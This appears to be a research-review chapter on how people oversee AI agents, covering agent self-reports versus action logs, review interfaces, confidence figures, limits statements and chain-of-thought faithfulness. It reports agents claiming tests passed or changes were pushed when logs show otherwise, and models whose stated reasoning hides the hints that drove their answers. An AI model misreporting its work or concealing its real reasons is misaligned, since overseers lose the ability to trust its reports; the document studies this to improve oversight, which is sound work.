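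*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of a coding agent's run. The agent writes a plan, which sets out what it intends to do, and a self-report, which is its closing message to the user. The software around the agent automatically records the third, a log of what the agent did. Many displays mix the three, so a reviewer may not know whether a line records an action or is only the agent's description of one.

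### Too long to read, too short to check

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 actions, and the median self-report made four claims about those actions. On average, a self-report referred to about 9% of the actions. An officer with fifteen minutes to review 59 steps by the benefits agent would have about fifteen seconds for each, and no time left to read the file. If she read only the self-report, she would learn nothing about most of the steps.

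Some of these self-reports included claims that the log didn't support. In one, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it wrote that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no such step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not estimate how common such claims are, because the judgments of the language model they used to check claims matched their own hand coding only 56% of the time.

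They did find that the further the agent departed from its plan, the more its self-report resembled the plan and the less it resembled the log. The measure is coarse, since it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing. But the finding suggests that a self-report is least useful as a guide to the log when the agent has departed from its plan, which is when a reviewer most needs to know what it did.

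### The aquarium task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time using the standard display, which shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and would visit four times in a year.

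Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate but still did not reach the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

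The ten wrong answers include both errors that participants failed to notice and problems that they saw but could not get the agent to fix. Results on the other tasks were better. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. In the failed pizza attempt, the agent wrote that there were three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

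### Three ways to shorten the trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main actions as linked boxes. A citation display gave a short justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and marked each requirement for a correct answer as met or unmet.

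The aquarium task shows how these displays differ. The saving is

4 × (2 × adult price + youth price) − cost of the passes,

if the two-year-old gets in free. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, a youth ticket $30 and the family's passes $250 (all invented prices). The right answer is $190. The agent opens the aquarium's website, reads the adult price, looks for the youth price without success, settles on $25, reads the pass prices and calculates a saving of $170. Its guess was only $5 too low, but the four visits turn that into a $20 error. If residents paid $5 less for each adult ticket and the family lived in Washington, the right answer would be $150. The four displays might present the youth price as follows.

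| Display | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Full trace | One line among dozens, in which the agent cannot find the youth price and estimates it |
| Flowchart | A box for "get ticket prices", leading to a box for "calculate saving" |
| Citations | "A youth ticket costs $25", with a link to a screenshot that does not show that price |
| Requirements and assumptions | "Youth price found" left unticked, and "assumes $25 for a youth ticket" and "assumes the family are not residents" in the list of assumptions |

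The guess is hard to spot in the flowchart because it is part of a sensible step. With the citation, the reviewer can find it only by following the link and noticing that something is missing. The specification explicitly states the guess and the assumption about residence, which the other displays can leave out.

The results of the second study followed the same order. Participants judged wrong outputs correctly in 9 of 23 cases (39%) with the flowchart, 12 (52%) with citations and 15 (65%) with the specification. They did well on right outputs with every display, judging 11 of 12 correctly with the flowchart, 10 with citations and all 12 with the specification. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement, so these figures are not exactly catch rates and false-alarm rates.

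The ranking is weak evidence because each display was tested on different tasks. One of the wrong outputs shown with the specification was that no gym within 200 metres of a park in Manhattan offered classes before 7am. A reviewer might doubt that with any of the displays. The specification was also the slowest to use, averaging 525 seconds per task compared with about 390 for each of the others, and participants using it went back to the full trace more often.

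### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study was a fairer test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the requirements and assumptions to the full trace, so reviewers could click an item to see the relevant step and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if it was contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half the outputs in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and which tasks were paired with which interface.

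They report differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in units of the data's spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Standard | New | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
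| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The gain in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The time saved is larger, but its interval includes zero, so the new interface may not have sped up error finding. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of 24 errors (54%) with both interfaces. They wrongly rejected two correct outputs (8%) with the standard interface and none with the new one, which accounts for the new interface's two extra correct judgements.

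Participants' confidence was also a worse guide to whether their approvals were correct with the new interface. With the standard interface, they were more confident on average when they accepted a right output (5.05) than a wrong one (3.64). With the new interface, the averages were almost the same, at 4.71 for right outputs and 4.82 for wrong ones. Having a colleague check the least confident approvals would have caught some errors with the standard interface, but might have helped little with the new one. The averages for wrong outputs come from only 11 acceptances per interface. The results are consistent with a separate 12-person study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which found that people's oversight of agents often lapses without their noticing.

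Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have encouraged false confidence. The researchers filled in the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list showed a tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Reviewers with less time might depend more on the display, which could help or harm their reviews.

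### When a reasonable process is evidence for the result

Six of the 12 participants in the second study justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Professionals use the same shortcut. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 software developers, found that they often treated an agent's plan, which is much quicker to read than its code, as an accurate representation of its work.

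A reviewer can safely infer a right result from a reasonable process only if the agent took the steps, carried out each one correctly and left out nothing the task required. A plan doesn't establish any of this, but a log can establish that the agent took the steps, and screenshots can help show whether it carried them out correctly. Whether the agent left anything out depends partly on what the user wanted, which the agent may not know.

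Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent takes 59 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and a single mistake spoils the result, the chance of a right result is 0.99 to the power of 59, or about 55%. Real agents do better than this simple model because they correct some of their mistakes and many steps don't affect the answer. But a reviewer who finds every step sensible in outline still hasn't ruled out a mistake in how the agent carried one of them out.

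A reviewer also learns little from a reasonable process if wrong outputs usually have one too. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 benefit files had wrong outputs. If the agent's steps look reasonable for 95% of the right outputs and 85% of the wrong ones, then 93 files have reasonable steps, and 17 of those have wrong outputs. Seeing reasonable steps therefore lowers the estimated chance of error only from 20% to 18%. Of the seven files where the steps look odd, three (43%) have wrong outputs. A reviewer thus has good reason to investigate odd steps, but little reason to stop checking because the steps look reasonable. Participants in the second study did sometimes catch errors by examining the agent's steps. One noticed that an agent looking for hikes recommended by people with children had never checked whether the hikes' reviewers had children.

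Normal-looking steps are much stronger evidence of a correct result when a mistake would show up as an odd step. If an agent uses a spreadsheet formula to calculate how much a family would save, and the log shows the formula and every price that went into it, a correct-looking calculation is good evidence that the total was calculated correctly, but no evidence that the prices are right.

Passing tests can mislead reviewers in a similar way. The interviewed developers often treated them as proof that the code was correct, though several added that this depends on the quality of the tests. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes that caused programs to behave differently from their documentation, and checked that the existing tests still passed after each one.

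### What the agent assumed, failed to find or passed over

Every run of the aquarium task, right or wrong, will probably include opening the website and multiplying by four, so these steps do little to help a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. An assumption is more useful to see, because it marks a point where the agent could have made a different choice, which might have changed the answer. Assumptions are also often quick to check, because the reviewer may know something the agent did not. For example, a parent knows whether the family lives in Washington without opening any screenshots.

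Knowing that a search failed helps a reviewer question what the agent did next. If the agent looked for the youth price, found nothing and then used $25 in its calculation, the number must have come from somewhere else. One participant in the second study ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find", whereas the other designs gave an impression of confidence without a basis.

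Reviewers can judge how much depends on a choice when they see the alternatives the agent rejected. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as an average or a weekend price. No single calculation is the correct one, so the agent could not have settled which to use by working harder. A log is especially weak here because it has no entry for an option the agent never considered. In the third study, all 12 participants thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and some wondered whether it had overlooked better sources.

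In the benefits office, a trace that included failed searches could expose the missing input. The officer would see that the agent had looked for a hospital letter and found none, even though the claimant's statement mentions a consultant. She could also use the trace to go straight to the doctor's note, where she could spot the misread date. Like the workflow explanation, the trace would not reveal the untested condition or the effect of the postcode.

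Lists of assumptions can mislead reviewers too. One participant in the third study accepted an answer partly because its stated assumptions made sense, but the answer could also have depended on unsound assumptions missing from the list. Automatically generated lists will probably miss more assumptions than the ones the researchers wrote by hand. Sun and colleagues took 100 real coding sessions in which a developer later objected to a choice the agent had made, and asked eight language models to identify that choice from the earlier part of the record. The best score was 0.52 out of 1. A short list should therefore come with a warning that it may be incomplete.

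### Reviewing code written by AI

Programmers have more experience than most people in reviewing agents' work. An agent typically submits its code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before adding it to a project. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and AI agents alone had reviewed most of the rest. Only about 16% had a recorded review involving a person, although people may have read others without commenting.

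Human-written code can go unreviewed too. In projects with both human-written and agent-written pull requests, 35% of the human-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 29% of the agent-written ones. Among those that were reviewed, people reviewed 25% of the human-written ones without any AI involvement, compared with 8% of the agent-written ones.

Programmers report being stricter with AI than this suggests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. Reasoning through the critical cases themselves counted as sufficient evidence for 55% when the changes were AI-written, compared with 28.5% when they were human-written. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. The survey recorded what people believe they do and did not measure how many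 errors they caught.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 385 participants, in which reviewers accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. Whether a revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI made no statistically supported difference. In the Greek grading experiment, by contrast, teachers corrected a harsh mark less if they believed an AI had given it. So a warning that an AI wrote the code may help reviewers less than splitting a large change into smaller ones.

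Giving the trace to another AI brings a different risk, that it will reject correct outputs. Chen and colleagues found more of these false alarms when accounts were more elaborate, but the increase came mainly from three openly available models, and two models from Anthropic barely changed. About 60% of the mistaken rejections cited uncertainty about which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Labelling each piece of evidence with its restaurant eliminated that complaint and, with the most elaborate accounts, cut the three models' false-alarm rates by 21 to 32 percentage points. People in the Magentic-UI studies more often made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong outputs, but they had to search for evidence against an answer, whereas Chen and colleagues always gave it to the models.

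## Known limits and stated uncertainty

Neither the workflow note nor the agent's trace would show that nobody had tested the system on people with the claimant's rare condition. The office would have to put that in a limits statement.

Statements about an AI's limits take three forms. A blanket disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", is the same on every output. A failure description identifies a type of case in which the AI can fail and, ideally, gives the error rate for it. A confidence figure, such as "82% sure", applies to a single output.

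A disclaimer appears on every file, so it can't help the officer tell which ones are more likely to be wrong. At most, it makes her more suspicious of all of them or gets her to read more carefully. A description of the system's failures gives her a reason to doubt some files more than others. A confidence figure for each file can do the same, provided it tends to be lower on wrong outputs than on right ones.

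### Where to spend the time

Suppose a tool errs on 5% of cases overall, but most of its errors are in files that officers can recognise, such as claims involving several illnesses, and these make up one tenth of all files.

| Files | Number | Wrong outputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable tenth | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| The rest | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The officers have time to study 100 of these files and must accept the rest after a glance. If they know about the weak tenth, they study those files and can find 32 of the 50 errors, or 64%. If they know only that the tool errs on 5% of cases, they have no reason to choose one file over another, and 100 files picked at random would contain about five of the 50 errors, or 10%.

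The description helps officers decide where to look, but they still have to read the files. Even in the weak tenth, 68 of the 100 outputs are right, so an officer who rejected them all unread would correct 32 errors and create 68. The gain also depends on officers picking the right files. If only 60 of the 100 files they picked belonged to the weak tenth, they would find about 20 errors, or 40% of the total.

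### Telling people where the AI fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment with 225 online workers and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and naming birds. One group worked alone, a second had an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and a third had the same AI plus notes on certain items, for example that the AI was right on only 20% of items of that type. Each person judged 30 items. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of the five items of one special type and one of the five of another.

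People with the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without notes in any of the three tasks. The notes clearly helped with only one of the six weak groups across the tasks, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart unaided, did worse when they saw the AI's answer, and recovered when a note warned them about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, credits the notes with better error checking in all three tasks, which is more than these results support.

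A warning can fail to help, as it did with the fake reviews. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right on one in five, the opposite answer is right on four in five. But participants who saw that warning did no better on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. They recommend short descriptions that cover only common or serious failures and make clear what to do about them.

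Their notes appeared on the affected items, so nobody had to work out which items the warning covered, as an officer with a list of weak points must. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this step with 20 people, recruited from doctoral students and their friends. Participants decided whether they would use a language model for each of 20 exam questions. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

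Eighteen of the 20 people got better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average gain was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). The study had no untaught comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit.

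An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions and found no improvement in people's final answers. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the AI is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question alone. A benefits officer is better able to do so, since deciding claims is her job.

They also propose two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern, 64% for the weak tenth in the example. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones, here 32 ÷ 68, or 0.47. They set a minimum error ratio of 0.5 for their tests but accept that a lower minimum may suit high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis. Real patterns may cover much less than 64% of errors. When they sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill involved,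 only one skill met the minimum for GPT-4o, and it covered 11% of the model's errors.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested blanket disclaimers and a form of confidence display on 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often.

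One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know their full situation. A third saw words highlighted in red or pink where the model had given them a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The d′ values, which measure how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, are calculated from the published rates.

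| Advice | Bad advice rejected (catch rate) | Good advice rejected (false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Answer implied | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

Highlighting mostly made people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect. The rise in the catch rate was statistically significant and the rise in the false-alarm rate was not, but d′, which measures how well people told the two kinds of advice apart, barely changed. Participants who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. A model can give a word a low probability because several other words would have fitted, so a red word may not mark a doubtful claim. The researchers didn't tell participants how they chose the words.

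Bo and colleagues found that the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed (p = 0.04), even though its wording was the same on both. It can only have worked by changing how people read. However, this was the only significant improvement among a dozen comparisons of that ratio, and it rests on two logic questions. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see constantly. Their participants saw it four times, whereas a benefits officer might see it on every file for years.

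Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one trial they describe, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

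### How far to believe a confidence figure

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough for a reviewer. The tool in the example could mark every output 95% and be calibrated, but the officers would not know which files to study. If it marked the weak tenth 68% and the rest 98%, it would still be calibrated, and officers could find 64% of the errors by studying that tenth first.

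Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The tool that always states 95% would score 0.048, and the one that separates the weak tenth would score 0.039. A small difference in the score can matter a lot to someone choosing what to read.

How well current models state their uncertainty depends on the model and the task. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, where lower is better. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random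 and always stating 25%.

The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz on reading charts. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol both had an average stated confidence of about 98 out of 100, but Gemini was right on 84% of the questions and GPT-5.6-sol on 97%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was also right on 97%, with an average stated confidence of 89.

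A second test by Sánchez was closer to the benefits office's work. Six models answered 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, first with only the relevant documents and then with many irrelevant ones added. The irrelevant documents lowered every model's accuracy, by 4 to 18 percentage points. An office that tested its model only on short, tidy files could therefore give its officers an error rate that is too low for long ones. The exact figures are uncertain, because an audit found that some of the study's conclusions depended on the automatic grading method.

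A model's estimates of its chances of success can be far too high and still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 problems that proved suitable, it put its chances at 62% on average and solved nine, or 10%. But when a problem it solved was paired at random with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70.

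These forecasts were made before the model attempted the problems, and nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely. If confidence in benefit recommendations behaved similarly, an officer could sensibly open the files with the lowest confidence figures first without believing the figures themselves. The office would have to check this on its own files by comparing the figures for outputs that turned out right with those for outputs that turned out wrong.

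### When reviewers have to discover the limits themselves

Many organisations provide no limits statement and expect staff to learn a system's weaknesses by using it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 participants used an AI less the more errors they saw in the diagrams it generated. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment left open whether people can learn which kinds of task an AI fails on.

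Two studies suggest that doctors find it much harder to learn from errors that are visible only as a pattern across cases. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups.

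| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity": treated / average rating | 89% / 69.5 | 78% / 67.6 |
| "Low sensitivity": treated / average rating | 56% / 51 | 37% / 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians treated "high sensitivity" patients more often and rated the drug as more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also believed an ineffective drug worked.

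By following the AI's labels, the physicians missed some of the evidence against those labels. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only about three untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. In the "low sensitivity" group, about 13 went untreated, and the average rating was close to correct. Missing evidence can't fully explain the high ratings, though. In the second experiment, about 19 "low sensitivity" patients went untreated and most of them recovered, yet physicians still gave the useless drug an average rating of 47.

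The physicians were not told whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed it was reliable and might have given the recoveries more weight if the instructions had called it experimental. The researchers did not test this. Real doctors also know far more about their patients than a label and an outcome.

A stated accuracy figure can go out of date while reviewers are relying on it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, including physicians and 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96%, but the researchers had set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third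 ten and none of the last ten.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They would have done better in the first block by accepting every recommendation. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors and accepted the other 42%. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported noticing this when asked directly about changes in the system.

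Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, but in the last block they scored 52% after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 65% for participants who saw it from the start. Their confidence in their own first judgements also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves rather than the system. Since every participant saw that figure, the trial can't show whether they would have done better without it.

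The decline was unusually steep, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong image, so the trial is a poor guide to how often doctors would miss an ordinary fault. It still casts doubt on whether reviewers will notice on their own when a stated error rate no longer holds. The hotline workers in Allegheny County did catch some faulty scores, but they could compare them with the families' intact records.

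### Testing the limits statement on the four errors

For the refused claim, the benefits office could add these lines to its workflow note:

> In June we tested this version of the AI on 600 past claims. It was wrong on about 5% of them overall, but on about a third of the 60 that involved several illnesses. None of the test claims involved a condition whose symptoms come and go. The AI sometimes misreads dates, so we ask you to check the start date against the doctor's note.

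The last sentence covers the out-of-range case. It gives no error rate, because nobody has measured one, but the officer can read the diagnosis in the file and see that the test results don't apply to this claimant. If the sentence referred to "unusual cases" or to a medical category she doesn't know, she would have to guess whether it applied. The heart-sound trial's instructions included the fact that the AI's training data came from people aged 21 or under. A doctor with a 60-year-old patient could use that fact in the same way without knowing anything about AI.

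A confidence figure is less dependable under untested conditions. The office can check its calibration only on cases like those it has tested, so it has no record of how often a 90% figure is right under an untested condition.

The sentence about dates could expose the visible slip because it describes a quick check that leads the officer to the one line in the doctor's note that contradicts the rationale.

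A limits statement can do little to reveal the missing letter. If the office had noticed that the AI does worse on claimants with recent hospital treatment, it could warn of this, but only the list of documents shows what was missing from this file. The model's confidence might also be high, because the papers it received support its answer.

Someone would find the hidden cause only by testing for it, for instance by changing the postcode on old claims and running them again. An office that found such an effect ought to fix it rather than warn officers about it. The fix can take time because, as Cabrera and colleagues note, developers who repair one failure in a model often cause others. In the meantime, a warning would give officers reason to look harder at refusals from certain areas, but it could not show that the postcode had decided any particular refusal.

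### After the model changes

A limits statement describes one version of a system on one set of cases. When the developer updates the model, it may make different errors. Stringham and colleagues found five weak skills in the older GPT-3.5-turbo and one in GPT-4o on the same mathematics problems. Confidence figures also need to be retested when the model changes. The worst-calibrated model in the study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's newest and did worse than Google's previous generation.

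An outdated statement of a model's limits can make review worse even when the new model is better. Suppose an update halves the errors in the 1,000 files from 50 to 25, with only two in the formerly weak tenth and 23 in the other 900 files. Officers who still study the old weak tenth find the two and miss the 23. Before the update they found 32 and missed 18, so more wrong decisions now go uncorrected.

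The office can reduce this risk by putting the model version and test date on the statement and withdrawing it when either is out of date. A change in the claims can also make the statement obsolete, even if the model hasn't changed. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect such shifts, because they can monitor results across many patients. Benefits officers might eventually notice that the listed files had stopped producing errors, but they couldn't find the new errors by studying those files. Someone would have to check a fresh sample of every kind of claim.

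## Why a stated reason is not an explanation of the model

In the benefits office, the model's rationale for recommending refusal is a paragraph about medical evidence. The model generated this paragraph the same way it generates any other text, and that process doesn't guarantee that the paragraph gives the real causes of the recommendation, even though it reads like an account of them.

An explanation of a model has to describe how the model computes its outputs. A model short enough to read can serve as its own explanation. For example, an office could score claims with a table that gives two points for each daily activity the claimant can't do alone and recommends refusal if the total is below eight. An officer could add up the points herself and see which answers would have to change for the claimant to qualify.

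Larger models need separate software to explain them. Feature attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. With text, the display usually highlights words, and with images it is a heatmap that colours the highest-scoring areas. A review of dental software, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, warns that a heatmap shows which areas influenced a model's output but not why. A bright patch over a lung could mean that the model responded to fluid, an old scar or a cable lying on the patient's chest. According to the review, software that outlines the bone, locates the edge of the enamel and measures the distance between them has an advantage, because a dentist would take the same measurement and can correct it by eye.

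Researchers also study a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output. They change some of these numbers and see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. It combined something like a lookup table of approximate sums with a direct calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as schools teach. According to the paper, the detailed methods do not scale to the largest models, and those that need less computation give only a coarse picture. A benefits officer is therefore unlikely to get such an explanation for a single claim.

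### Where the stated reasons come from

A model often produces its rationale after its decision. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reads chest X-rays and explains its findings in words. The system first predicts a finding, such as pneumonia, and then generates text from the image and the predicted finding, so the text can't have led to the prediction. The text sounds like a radiologist's because the researchers trained the system on sentences from real radiology reports.

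In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 solved the problems, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments for R1's answers. A rationale like this shows that it is possible to make a case for the output, which is also true of many wrong outputs.

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace can influence the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting text into the traces of three models. Without the insertion, more than 99% of responses contained an item the researchers expected. The inserted text cut that share by 73 to 92 percentage points.

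But the path through the trace is only one route from the prompt to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) contrasts it with a shortcut that bypasses the trace. Both can operate at once, because a language model can use the prompt as well as the trace while it generates the answer. In the refused claim, the medical evidence could have influenced the answer through the trace while the postcode influenced it directly.

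Summarising the trace for users can lose more information, and even a perfect summary can show only what the trace contained. Palod and colleagues used a third model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the summaries for their experiment.

A language model can write a citation from memory, in which case the cited document may not exist. In other systems, software first retrieves passages and the model attaches their labels to its sentences, so the reviewer can at least open the cited passage. A passage that supports the claim is evidence for the claim, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on the passage or cited it afterwards.

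### Faithful and plausible reasons

Kayser and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, but a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. It can leave out minor computations, but if reversing a stated step would not change the answer, that step was not one of the reasons.

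A rationale is faithful if it gives the model's actual reason, even if that reason is wrong. For example, if the model recommended refusing a claim because it misread March 2025 as March 2026, a rationale that cites March 2026 is faithful. A rationale about medical evidence is unfaithful if the model based its recommendation on the postcode, even if every sentence in the rationale is true. Both rationales look plausible to the officer.

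Researchers often overlook the difference too. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about reasoning traces. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers create a case in which they know what caused the answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

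Suppose a hint changes the answers to 100 of 400 questions, and the trace mentions the hint in 25 of those 100. The acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 300 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 on two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but they never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning. When it led them to a wrong answer, they still argued for that answer in detail.

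In 2025, Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates were low, but reasoning models still acknowledged hints more often than their predecessors. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used different hints, which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length.

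By 2026, the rate at which models acknowledged hints varied widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six types of hint. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

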